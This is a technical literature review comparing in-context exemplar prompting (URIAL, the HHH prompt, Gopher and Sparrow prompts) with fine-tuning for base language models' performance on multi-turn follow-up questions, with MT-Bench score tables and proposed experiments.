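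A result on the tuned Mistral suggests that the style of the exemplars' answers explains only part of the harm to follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's exemplars and kept the answers, so the model still saw the same greetings and lists. Its first-turn score was almost the same as with the full exemplars, 7.53 compared with 7.58. Its second-turn score was 6.85, compared with 6.48 with the full exemplars and 7.18 with no prompt. About half of the harm to follow-ups therefore disappeared when the prompt no longer showed complete exchanges.

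Both explanations are probably partly right. A follow-up that asks for an unusual format but can be answered well without the earlier exchange would help to tell them apart. If the model imitates the exemplars' style, its score should still drop, but mistaking the follow-up for the start of a new conversation should not lower it.

The model may also be imitating in a simpler way, by copying recent tokens. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) examines whether a model learning from its prompt does this or gathers evidence about hidden structure. If copying were the main cause, the model's own first answer should influence the follow-up more than the exemplars do, because it is more recent. A repeated greeting could then come from either the exemplars or that first answer.

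### Prompt length

More exemplars also make the prompt longer, and length alone can make a model perform worse. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to problems that models could otherwise solve. With 30,000 added tokens, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the added text was only blank space, and when the relevant information came right before the question, as the first exchange does when a user asks a follow-up.

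Length could therefore explain some of the harm from 50 or 250 exemplars. But it poorly explains the effect of URIAL's three exemplars, because they and the rules together take up only about a thousand tokens.

Too many examples can also lower scores on tasks without a follow-up. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, saw this in some models classifying software requirements. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, found that a tuned 70B Llama model got worse at sorting bank customers' requests when the prompt had the most examples. They suggest that examples in a very long prompt compete for the model's attention.

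In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding exemplars mostly didn't make first answers worse. In a separate test on 805 single questions, Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rate was 12.0% with one SkillMix exemplar, 14.9% with ten and 13.8% with 50, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 8.7% to 15.1% and then 15.5%. If prompt length or competition for attention were the main problem, first answers should have suffered too, because the prompt is almost as long on the first turn as on the second.

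This argument has a gap, because only a follow-up requires the model to use earlier text. A long prompt might make it harder to use the earlier exchange without making it harder to answer a new question. Researchers could check by replacing the exemplars with ordinary prose of the same length, or with one long dialogue. There is already some evidence against length as the main cause, because exemplars that include a follow-up make the prompt even longer but raise the second-turn score.

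## Whether exemplars with several turns repair the fall

Exemplars that include a follow-up can shrink a base model's second-turn fall to about the same size as that of its tuned version. The best evidence is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on two small models. Every prompt with follow-ups cut the fall by almost half or more in one model, but only one prompt made a large difference in the other.

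Before URIAL existed, researchers prompted base models with whole conversations and had people test the results in live chat. These tests, from 2021 and 2022, show that such prompts can sustain a conversation. They can't show how much quality fell between turns, because the researchers didn't score opening questions and follow-ups separately.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic prompted base models with up to 52 billion parameters to act as assistants. Their 4,600-word prompt contains 14 fictional conversations. Two of the researchers wrote it informally, before they had any tests to optimize it for.

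The GitHub user jareddk posted the full text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Thirteen of the 14 conversations have at least one follow-up. The assistant replies 55 times, with a median of 3 replies per conversation and a range of 1 to 15. Two long conversations, one about a friend's parenting and one about a medical symptom, contain 25 of the replies.

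Many of these exchanges include follow-ups that depend on earlier messages, which URIAL leaves out. In one, the user asks the assistant to paraphrase a paragraph about changing a lightbulb, then to condense it to one sentence, and then to mention the stairwell. The last version mentions the stairwell and is still one sentence, so the prompt includes an example of an earlier requirement that still applies. In others, the assistant asks a clarifying question and the user just answers "Yeah", which means nothing without the question.

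The prompt also has a line of dashes between conversations, and its first sentence describes the text as a series of dialogues with various people. These features distinguish a new conversation from a new message in the same conversation. URIAL uses the label "# Query:" for both.

To compare versions of the assistant, Askell and colleagues paid contractors to chat with two models at once. Both models answered each message, and the contractor chose the more helpful and honest reply. The contractors made about 6,000 comparisons, typically three to five per conversation, so many of the comparisons were between replies to follow-ups.

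With one example conversation in its prompt, the 52B model won 47% of comparisons against the same model with all 14, and the 13B model won 44% in the same test against itself. The other 13 conversations therefore seem to have helped only a little. But the contractors who judged the comparisons may have missed some of the difference. They preferred the 52B model to the 13B model only 55% of the time, and Askell and colleagues blame this on the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

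This study did not include a prompt made only of single-turn exemplars. Askell and colleagues also left out unprompted models, which they thought very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop in the right place.

Even with this prompt, the models kept writing past the end of their answers. In a separate test, Askell and colleagues asked the models to complete unfinished sentences, and the models often added the user's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!" Such a message responds to the answer rather than asking an unrelated question, which suggests that the models were treating the text as a dialogue. However, the study did not compare this prompt with single-turn exemplars, which might have produced the same result.

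### Moving the prompt into the weights

A prompt of this length takes up most of the model's input. The models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the 14 conversations left room for only about 1,500. Askell and colleagues therefore developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it:

1. They put the prompt, followed by the label "Human:", in front of many pieces of text. Half the text was ordinary pretraining data. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had the label "Assistant:" before each answer.
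2. They ran the 52B model over this text and saved its 50 most probable next tokens at each position, with their probabilities.
3. They removed the prompt and fine-tuned models of all sizes on the same text, so that their probabilities moved closer to the saved ones.

This training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it:

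L(θ) = D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is the text after it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training.

Fine-tuning a model on the prompt has a different effect from context distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. Given the list as a prompt, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such texts start with 1, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Similarly, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations makes a model more likely to write conversations like them, whereas context distillation makes it answer a new message as if they were in its prompt.

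Contractors slightly preferred the prompted models to the distilled ones, which won 46% of comparisons at both 13B and 52B. Distillation therefore preserved most of the prompt's effect on live conversations, but it changed the models' weights, so they are no longer base models.

### Live dialogue with Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler prompt for Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt is a single conversation of 13 exchanges, about 800 tokens long. The real user's first message starts the fourteenth exchange, so there is no boundary between the example and the real conversation. The fictional user often changes the subject but also refers back, for example by asking whether Joe Biden is a better president than "the last guy".

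To see whether training would work better than this prompt, Rae and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue. They found this text by searching the web part of the pretraining data for passages laid out like interview transcripts. Both versions used the same prompt. At each turn, participants saw a reply from each version and chose the better one. The conversation then continued with the reply from one particular version, regardless of which reply the participant had chosen.

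With this design, both models always answered from the same history, so neither was disadvantaged by its own earlier mistakes. Across 1,400 ratings, the two did not differ significantly. Participants preferred the fine-tuned version 50% of the time when the conversation continued with the prompted model's replies and 49% when it continued with the fine-tuned model's, with a margin of 4 percentage points in both cases.

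The fine-tuned Gopher had only been trained further to predict dialogue from the web. Unlike Llama-2-chat, it had not been trained on human ratings or examples of good assistant replies, so the tie is less impressive than it sounds. The result does suggest that an 800-token conversation in the prompt can help as much as training on billions of tokens of ordinary dialogue.

Rae and colleagues also printed transcripts with as many as eight user messages. In one, the user asks Gopher to pretend to be Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician. Gopher answers four more questions as Lovelace, including "Do you know him?", which refers to Charles Babbage, and drops the role when the user tells it to stop. So a base model with this prompt could follow an instruction from several messages earlier.

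In another, less successful transcript, Gopher gives the weight of a Tyrannosaurus as up to 10 tons, then puts this at about three times the weight of a poodle. Two messages later it gives a poodle's weight as no more than 22 pounds, which would make the dinosaur about 900 times as heavy. Rae and colleagues say that reasoning failures are common in longer dialogues, but they give no count. Some of these failures may just be bad arithmetic, since Gopher also gave 5 as the answer to 15 × 7, a question that requires no memory of the conversation.

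### The prompted baseline for Sparrow

A year later, DeepMind used a similar prompt as the baseline for Sparrow, an assistant trained with human feedback. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built both on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the baseline could search the web, and its prompt shows how to interpret a follow-up. The user asks what color the sky is and then asks "Why?" The next line is the search query "why is sky blue", which restates the follow-up as a question that makes sense by itself.

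Glaese and colleagues collected 200 conversations in which people asked factual questions and follow-ups, half with Sparrow and half with the prompted model without search. Participants rated the prompted model trustworthy or very trustworthy in 54% of conversations, compared with 69% for Sparrow. Sparrow's other advantages probably explain part of that gap. It could search the web, and it generated eight replies to each message, then chose the best using models trained on human ratings.

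The gap was smaller when the prompted model could search too. In conversations of several turns, raters judged 70% of its replies with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 78% for Sparrow and 68% for a version of Sparrow that chose between only two replies. But the prompted model gave evidence on just 70% of the turns that needed it, compared with 87% for the two-reply version, so the prompted model may not have given evidence on some of the harder questions.

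The prompt didn't remove the basic problems either. Glaese and colleagues report that the prompted model often broke their rules for helpfulness, which included answering the user's question, staying on topic and not repeating itself.

### Adding follow-ups to URIAL

Zhao and colleagues tested exemplars with several turns on the base models Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the two turns of MT-Bench separately. The idea came partly from LIMA, a fine-tuning study in which adding a few dialogues improved multi-turn chat. One kind of prompt extended each of URIAL's three exemplars with a follow-up question and answer. The other kept the original URIAL exemplars and added three or six two-turn exemplars from SkillMix.

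SkillMix has only single-turn examples, so Zhao and colleagues picked some at random and had GPT-4o continue them. They showed it each question and answer and told it to ask a follow-up question and answer it. The instruction didn't specify what kind of follow-up.

The prompts with added exemplars came in two formats. One had no explanation of the different kinds of exemplar. The other grouped the single-turn and two-turn exemplars separately and introduced each group with a tag, a short line stating how many examples followed and of which kind.

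| Prompt | Mistral, turn 1 → turn 2 | Fall | Llama, turn 1 → turn 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 6.52 → 5.68 | 0.84 | 6.25 → 5.17 | 1.08 |
| Original URIAL | 6.99 → 5.55 | 1.44 | 6.95 → 5.31 | 1.64 |
| Two-turn URIAL | 7.18 → 5.68 | 1.50 | 7.31 → 6.44 | 0.87 |
| URIAL and 3 two-turn exemplars | 7.46 → 5.88 | 1.58 | 7.21 → 6.43 | 0.78 |
| The same, with tags | 7.20 → 6.31 | 0.89 | 7.22 → 6.71 | 0.51 |
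| URIAL and 6 two-turn exemplars | 7.18 → 5.89 | 1.29 | 7.14 → 6.26 | 0.88 |
| The same, with tags | 7.24 → 5.78 | 1.46 | 6.89 → 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Tuned model, no exemplars | 8.06 → 7.21 | 0.85 | 8.27 → 7.73 | 0.54 |

All five prompts with follow-ups gave higher second-turn scores than the original URIAL. Adding single-turn SkillMix exemplars had lowered those scores, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having more exemplars.

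Two-turn URIAL gives the cleanest comparison because its first questions and answers are the same as in the original. For Llama, the added follow-ups raised the first-turn score by 0.36 points and the second-turn score by 1.13, which cut the fall between turns almost in half. For Mistral, they raised the scores by only 0.19 and 0.13, so the fall became slightly larger. Mistral's second-turn score of 5.68 was the same as with no prompt.

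With three added exemplars, the tags raised the second-turn score by 0.43 points for Mistral and 0.28 for Llama. With six, they lowered Mistral's score by 0.11 and raised Llama's by 0.07. It isn't clear why tags would help with three exemplars and not with six, though chance may partly explain the difference. Over 80 answers, a gain of 0.43 points totals about 34 points, roughly what four answers would add by improving from a 1 to a 9.

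Going from three two-turn exemplars to six never raised the second-turn score by more than 0.01 points. With tags, it lowered the score by 0.53 for Mistral and 0.38 for Llama. The drop could be due to the longer prompt or to a less suitable random choice of exemplars. The table has only one result for each prompt, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### How much of the gap closes

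Both models scored best on the second turn when the prompt contained three two-turn exemplars with tags. The next table compares this prompt with the original URIAL. Each gap is the tuned model's score minus the base model's, and the excess fall is the second-turn gap minus the first-turn gap.

| Base model and prompt | Gap on turn 1 | Gap on turn 2 | Excess fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original URIAL | 1.07 | 1.66 | 0.59 |
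| Mistral, best prompt | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Llama, original URIAL | 1.32 | 2.42 | 1.10 |
| Llama, best prompt | 1.05 | 1.02 | −0.03 |

The excess fall almost disappears for both models. Llama's second-turn score rises by 1.40 points and its first-turn score by 0.27, so most of the improvement is specific to follow-ups. Its new second-turn score of 6.71 is slightly higher than the 6.61 that the much larger Llama-2-70B got with the original URIAL.

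Each base model still scores about one point lower than its tuned version, but the gap is now almost the same on both turns. The remaining gap seems to come from generally weaker answers rather than a particular weakness in conversation.

This is the most favorable reading of the results because it uses the best of five prompts. That prompt was chosen by its score on the same 80 conversations, so luck probably inflates its result. Averaging all five prompts avoids this problem. Mistral's average fall is then 1.34 points and its excess is 0.49, not much less than the 0.59 with URIAL. Llama's average fall is 0.72 and its excess is only 0.18, compared with 1.10 with URIAL.

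The repair in Llama therefore doesn't depend much on the exact prompt. The evidence for a repair in Mistral is a single result from a prompt with tags, and the same prompt without tags gave the largest fall in Mistral's column. Another run with newly chosen exemplars might not reproduce the repair in Mistral.

The Llama result also suggests that the wrong kind of exemplar is a more likely main cause of the excess than the repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues kept the penalty on the base model throughout and used the same benchmark questions, but changing the exemplars removed nearly all of Llama's excess. That should not have happened if the penalty were the main cause, unless the new exemplars happened to compensate for it.

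### What the added follow-ups change

Exemplars with several turns may improve follow-up answers because they include questions that stay on the same subject as the previous answer. With the original URIAL, by the time a user asks a follow-up, the document has moved from an answer to a new question three times, twice between exemplars and once when the user's conversation begins, and the subject has changed each time.

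Two-turn URIAL has six exemplar turns, three of which are follow-ups (50%). Adding three two-turn exemplars to the original three gives 3 follow-ups in 9 turns (33%), and adding six gives 6 in 15 (40%). If second-turn scores depended only on these shares, two-turn URIAL should score best, followed by the prompt with six added exemplars and then the one with three.

The untagged scores don't follow that order. Llama scores about the same with two-turn URIAL (6.44) and with three added exemplars (6.43), and slightly lower with six (6.26). Mistral scores lowest of the three with two-turn URIAL. Seeing a few follow-ups may matter more than how common they are, or the quality of the particular exemplars may hide the effect of frequency.

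GPT-4o's writing could also explain some of the gain. Its follow-up answers add good examples of assistant prose, which may help the model even on first questions. First-turn scores rose in nine of the ten results with two-turn exemplars, although answering a first question doesn't depend on any earlier exchange. The second-turn gain that Huang and colleagues found for Llama-2-70B with GPT-4's exemplar answers fits this explanation.

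Shuffling the follow-ups would help separate these explanations. Researchers could take the same two-turn exemplars and move each follow-up question and its answer to a different exemplar, so that the prompt contained the same text but the second exchanges no longer continued the first. If second-turn scores stayed high, the model would be benefiting from GPT-4o's prose. If they dropped back to URIAL's level while first-turn scores did not drop, it would be learning from the connection between turns.

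The kind of follow-up may also matter. Follow-ups in MT-Bench are often requests for a rewrite under a new restriction. A model prompted only to write a follow-up question might mostly produce requests for more detail. The lightbulb conversation in Askell and colleagues' prompt, where the user keeps revising the same sentence, is closer to what the benchmark tests.

### Conversations with more than one follow-up

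Each of Zhao and colleagues' exemplars has one question and one follow-up, as does each MT-Bench conversation. In two-turn URIAL, every first answer is followed by a follow-up question and every second answer by a new subject. A model that copies this pattern would predict a follow-up exactly where MT-Bench has one.

A base model prompted with two-turn exemplars would tend to treat the user's third message as the start of a new subject. Suppose someone asks for a packing list, then says the trip is in January, and then writes, "Add something for my daughter." The model might recommend gifts instead of adding a child's coat to the list. Two-turn exemplars could therefore move the problem from the second turn to the third. MT-Bench can't detect this because it ends after the second answer.

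Exemplars of different lengths should avoid the problem. In Askell and colleagues' prompt, a conversation may end after one reply or continue for 15, so the number of messages is a weak clue to when the subject will change. Gopher's prompt contains only one conversation. Both models handled longer chats, but neither study compared early and late replies with a tuned model's replies to the same messages.

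One could test this by giving the same base model two prompts of equal length, one made of two-turn exemplars and the other of dialogues that vary from one turn to perhaps six. The tuned model would answer the same series of messages. If the fixed pattern hurts, the base model should do worse with the first prompt from the third turn onward, even if it does equally well with both on the second.

Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-Base would be the most useful models to test, because they had the largest excess falls with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose excess falls were much smaller. The newer one, Llama-3.1-8B, was released in July 2024, so these results may not carry over to later base models.

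## Whether fine-tuning on the same examples does better

To test whether prompting causes a base model's trouble with follow-ups, researchers can put a set of examples in the prompt of one copy of the model and fine-tune another copy on the same set. If both copies handle follow-ups badly, the examples are probably the cause, but if only the prompted copy does, the cause is having the examples in the prompt. The developer's official tuned model is a poor comparison because the developer usually trained it on far more examples than fit in a prompt, and often on human preferences too.

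Zhao and colleagues compared prompting base models with fine-tuning them on the same examples, and the fine-tuned models handled follow-ups better. But the scores of some other models fine-tuned on single-turn examples have dropped even more between turns than those of prompted models, so fine-tuning does not reliably fix the problem.

### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Zhao and colleagues used Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the base models from their tests of long prompts, and again took the examples from SkillMix, which has no follow-ups. They fine-tuned the models on 3 to 250 examples, the same numbers as in the prompts, and then on larger sets up to all 4,000. They ran each fine-tuning with five random seeds for Mistral and three for Llama, usually picking new examples at random each time.

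Training made six passes over sets of up to 300 examples and 15 passes over larger sets. With three examples, this comes to only about ten updates of the weights. The model still answered well, although Zhao and colleagues had expected it to overfit after repeated training on so few examples.

On opening questions, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well for Mistral up to 50 examples, about as many as its input can hold. The fine-tuned model kept improving with more examples. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 or 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, which had 20 to 30.

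As the number of examples grew, the prompted models got worse at follow-ups, while the fine-tuned Mistral improved until it came close to the official tuned version, which scores 7.21. The fine-tuned Llama was also consistently better at follow-ups than the prompted one. With 3 to 30 examples, the prompted Llama gave better first answers than the fine-tuned one but worse follow-up answers, so mistakes carried over from the first turn are unlikely to explain the difference.

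The result suggests that single-turn examples don't have to harm follow-ups. When the examples are in the prompt, the changes of subject between them remain in the model's input throughout the conversation. In fine-tuning, each example is normally a separate text that ends with the answer, so the model learns how to answer a question but not what comes next. When the fine-tuned model is used, its input contains only the real conversation, so nothing in it suggests that the next question will be unrelated.

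Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues used to train their prompt into the model's weights, could test this explanation. If a model distilled from URIAL's single-turn examples also handled follow-ups badly, the cause would be what the model had inferred from the list of exchanges, not whether that information was in the prompt or the weights.

The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because the decoding settings may have differed. Zhao and colleagues mention a repetition penalty only for base models. If their own fine-tuned copies ran without it, those copies could reuse words from the first answer more freely. The penalty probably doesn't explain the opposite trends, though, because the prompted models' first answers didn't get steadily worse as the prompt grew.

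Example quality mattered for both methods. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with random examples from Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 instructions of varying complexity. Both prompting and fine-tuning led to clearly lower scores with these examples than with SkillMix examples, on both turns. Fine-tuning on the weaker examples hurt Llama less than Mistral, possibly because a better base model can make up for some of their flaws.

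### Fine-tuned models that fall further than prompted ones

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned base models, which produced much worse follow-ups. They trained each size of Llama-2 on two sets of examples: a version of Alpaca with 56,000 instructions and answers generated by GPT-4, and the LIMA set, which they describe as 1,000 high-quality examples created by people. The table shows first-turn and second-turn scores on MT-Bench.

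| Llama-2 size | Base with URIAL | Fine-tuned on LIMA | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Meta's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.39 → 2.31 | 4.10 → 2.61 | 5.45 → 2.59 | 6.54 → 4.88 |
| 13B | 4.71 → 2.78 | 4.86 → 2.78 | 5.95 → 2.68 | 6.71 → 5.05 |
| 70B | 6.34 → 4.34 | 5.85 → 3.50 | 6.64 → 3.03 | 6.65 → 5.98 |

The 70B model fine-tuned on Alpaca scores 6.64 on opening questions, almost the same as the 6.65 of Meta's tuned version. On follow-ups it scores 3.03, about half the Meta version's 5.98. Its score falls by 3.61 points between turns, compared with 2.00 for the same base model with URIAL. Fine-tuning on the 56,000 examples raised the second-turn score by only 0.15 points over the base model with no prompt.

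The results at the smaller sizes conflict less with those of Zhao and colleagues. The fine-tuned 7B models score about 0.3 points higher on follow-ups than the prompted one, and the three 13B models are within 0.1 points of each other. The prompted model is clearly better only at 70B.

The Alpaca models have higher average scores than the LIMA models only because they do better on the first turn. On the second turn, the LIMA models score slightly higher at every size, although they trained on about a fiftieth as many examples. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the averages that the amount of training data matters more than its quality for conversations with several turns.

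These results also come from different kinds of tests. Neither training set consists of URIAL's three exemplars, so the comparison changes the examples as well as whether they are in the prompt or the training data.

### What could explain the conflict

The two studies trained their models very differently. The table compares the largest run by Zhao and colleagues with both of Huang and colleagues' training sets. The number of updates is estimated from the number of examples, the passes through the data and the batch size (the number of examples per update).

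| Setting | SkillMix | Alpaca | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Mistral-7B-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2 | Llama-2 |
| Examples | 4,000 | 56,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes through the data | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Longest training text, in tokens | 2,048 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Updates | About 470 | About 10,500 (5,250 at 70B) | About 940 (470 at 70B) |

The 512-token limit in fine-tuning could have hurt the Alpaca models on follow-ups. It is roughly 400 English words, enough for most single questions and answers, but many conversations exceed it by the middle of the second answer. The model is then writing at a length it never reached in fine-tuning. The LIMA models had a much higher limit, and their scores fell less at every size. But the 70B LIMA model's score still fell by 2.35 points, more than the 70B model's did with URIAL, so the length limit can't be the whole explanation.

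The content of the examples probably also matters. SkillMix questions are deliberately difficult, with long, detailed answers, while Alpaca is closer to a large collection of short tasks. A model trained for thousands of updates on short, isolated answers may learn to treat every message as a new task. Zhao and colleagues found that follow-up scores were still improving at 4,000 examples, but nobody has shown that this would continue up to 56,000, especially with weaker data.

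Huang and colleagues also used a different training method, QLoRA, which compresses the base model's weights to 4 bits each, then freezes them and trains small added matrices. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 25 to 100 times Zhao and colleagues'. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because methods like QLoRA usually need higher rates.

Another possible cause is the template, the format in which the software presents the conversation to the model. If the model was fine-tuned on single exchanges, none of its training examples included a second user message in that format. The software could repeat the labels for each message or put the entire history into one instruction, and the model might handle one much better than the other. Huang and colleagues describe their training settings but not their template for follow-ups. URIAL avoids this problem because it formats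 follow-ups exactly like the questions in its exemplars.

Decoding settings are a weaker explanation. Huang and colleagues appear to have used the same settings for prompted and fine-tuned models, so the settings alone can't explain why the fine-tuned 70B model fell further. They might still have affected the models differently, for example if fine-tuned models got stuck in loops more often without a repetition penalty.

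The base models also differed in how well they handled follow-ups before fine-tuning. Without a prompt, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B scored above 5 on follow-ups and Llama-2-70B below 3, although the studies' settings differ. If the newer models already handled follow-ups fairly well, fine-tuning only had to preserve that ability, whereas Llama-2 had more to learn from the training data. Training Llama-2 on SkillMix, or Mistral on Alpaca with a higher length limit, would show which of these differences matters most.

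### Adding dialogues to the training data

If the examples are part of the problem, adding a few dialogues to the training set might fix it. *LIMA* (2023), which introduced the LIMA set, tested this on a LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 1,000 single exchanges. The researchers held ten live conversations with the model and labeled each reply as a fail, a pass or excellent. The model often referred to earlier messages correctly, but in six of the ten it failed to follow the user's request within the first three exchanges.

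The researchers then collected 30 dialogues and fine-tuned a new model from the same base on all 1,030 examples. They repeated the ten conversations with the same prompts and reported a "leap in capability". The dialogues made up only 3% of the examples, so the improvement can't have come simply from having more data. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompting, where including a few two-turn examples in prompts raised follow-up scores. But ten conversations are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and a live conversation goes differently each time.

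This might also help explain Huang and colleagues' result. They count 1,000 examples in the LIMA set, which suggests they left out the 30 dialogues. If so, their LIMA models are closer to the version that failed in six of ten conversations than to the improved one.

Graf and colleagues tested the same idea in 2026 on Olmo 3 7B, whose fine-tuning data consisted mostly of single exchanges. They built dialogues backward from existing requests by having GPT-4.1 write up to seven earlier user messages for each request. These messages either asked about something related or paraphrased the request, as a dissatisfied user might. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the replies. Some training sets also included dialogues in which a model played both the user and the assistant.

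The model's answer in a conversation beat its own answer to the same request alone 30.1% of the time before fine-tuning on 10,000 of the constructed dialogues, and 42.9% of the time afterward. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.0% to 24.1% in conversation, but only from 23.9% to 25.1% on single requests. Fine-tuning therefore mainly improved how the model handled conversations, rather than its answers in general.

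The extra fine-tuning lowered accuracy at following checkable instructions from 81.3% to 76.7%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.7% to 61.4%. Graf and colleagues avoided these losses by instead adding dialogues to the preference data, the pairs of better and worse replies that the model learns from. Adding 20,000 dialogues hardly changed the model's scores for instructions and knowledge. It raised the model's win rate against its own single-turn answers from 35.0% to 44.2%, though its answers in conversation were still usually worse.

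### Heavier training on single questions

Two other lines of work appear to show that models handle follow-up questions worse the more heavily they are trained on single questions, although the cause is less clear than the researchers suggest.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained base models on their own output over several rounds, using a method called I-SHEEP. In each round, the current model writes instructions and answers, scores them and discards those with low scores. The researchers then fine-tune the original base model on the rest, and the resulting model writes the next round's data. They tested this mainly on Qwen-1.5 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

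The largest model improved for five rounds on a test of instruction following, but second-turn scores on MT-Bench dropped sharply after the fourth round. Liang and colleagues think this was because the models had written only single-turn examples, which would not teach them to handle a second turn and might make them worse at it.

That can only be part of the explanation, because the data was single-turn in the earlier rounds too. Each round also started again from the base model, so the drop didn't come from training the same weights repeatedly. Something else about the later data must have changed. The examples may have become narrower or more uniform as each model learned from the previous one's writing. Someone could test this by having the models write dialogues as well and checking whether the drop still occurred.

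Zhu, Zhang and Wang found a clearer decline with preference data in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025). They first fine-tuned four base models on UltraChat, a set of multi-turn dialogues. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with only single-turn examples.

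Instead of retraining the whole model, they added one layer at the bottom and trained only that. Users can then adjust how strongly the preference training affects each reply. The software computes the logits for the next token twice, with and without the added layer, and combines them:

z = λ · z(with layer) + (1 − λ) · z(without layer)

The preference training has no effect at λ = 0, its normal effect at λ = 1, and an exaggerated effect at higher values. If a token's logit is 10 without the layer and 12 with it, setting λ to 2 raises the logit to 14.

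For Qwen2.5-7B, stronger preference training improved first answers but eventually ruined answers to follow-up questions. A Qwen model judged the answers in this table, so the scores aren't comparable with scores given by GPT-4. The last column shows the results of training on the UltraChat dialogues twice instead of once before the preference training.

| λ | After one pass through the dialogues | After two passes |
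|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 → 7.01 | 7.60 → 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.17 → 7.53 | 8.14 → 7.48 |
| 1 | 8.21 → 6.70 | 8.56 → 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 → 5.94 | 8.48 → 7.21 |
| 2 | 8.51 → 5.58 | 8.51 → 7.06 |

After one pass through the dialogues, the drop in score between turns grew from 0.42 points at λ = 0 to 2.93 at λ = 2. After a second pass, the largest drop was 1.45. Zhu and colleagues conclude that single-turn preference data made the model better at following single instructions but worse at using context, and that more training on dialogues protected against this loss.

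Lowering λ partway through the conversation improved the follow-up answers. When the model wrote its first answers at λ = 2 and its follow-up answers at λ = 0.3, it scored 7.71 on follow-ups, compared with 5.58 at λ = 2 throughout. The first answers were written at λ = 2 in both cases, so the strong preference training lowered the score by making the model worse at writing the follow-up answers themselves.

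Their other results show that single-turn preference data doesn't always lower second-turn scores. The other three models scored higher on the second turn at every tested λ above 0 than at 0. When the researchers applied DPO to the whole model instead of one added layer, second-turn scores rose in all four models, and Qwen2.5-7B's went from 7.01 to 7.80.

The added layer may therefore explain more of the decline than the data does. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report the same decline in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) and call it an alignment tax, meaning an ability lost as a side effect of alignment. But they also combined the logits of the original Qwen2.5-7B model and the fully retrained one at λ = 2. This exaggerates the effect of the same single-turn preference data, yet the combined model scored 8.59 on opening questions and 8.28 on follow-ups, higher than any result with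 the added layer.

### Multi-turn gaps in tuned models

Even extensive post-training doesn't make a model as good over several messages as it is in one. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 tuned models on six kinds of task. Performance dropped by an average of 39% when a simulated user revealed the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once. The models became somewhat less capable, but most of the drop came from lower reliability. A model that made a mistake usually didn't recover from it.

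In an invented example of such a test, the complete problem is "A baker makes 40 rolls, sells three quarters of them and gives 4 to a neighbor. How many are left?" The answer is 6. In the conversational version, the user first asks how many rolls the baker has left, then gives the three facts in separate messages. A model that answers after learning only that the baker made 40 rolls has to guess the rest.

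*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes this kind of guessing as a major cause of the drop. A model fills in missing details with its own assumptions, answers too early and then sticks to those assumptions when the user supplies the real details. The researchers tested five tuned models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks delivered in several messages and on the same facts listed in one message. Performance was at least 31% lower with several messages.

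Their training method has two stages. First, they fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing information, and answers only when it has everything it needs. Second, they give the original model all the facts in one message, give a copy the same facts spread over a conversation, and train the copy to bring its next-token probabilities for the final answer closer to the original's. This stage resembles context distillation, except that the teacher (the original) and the student (the copy) receive the same information in different layouts.

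The researchers measured how much of the gap this closed with a recovery rate:

R = (score after training − score before) / (single-message score − score before)

In the formula for R, every score except the single-message score comes from conversations. If a model solved 80% of problems from one message and 50% in conversation, and training raised the conversation score to 77%, the model would have recovered 27 of the 30 percentage points it lost, so R would be 90%. On school mathematics problems, the five models recovered 75–100% of the gap between their conversation and single-message scores, and reached 92–100% of their single-message scores. The training changed only small added matrices, as in Huang and colleagues' study, so that technique doesn't in itself prevent a model from handling conversations well.

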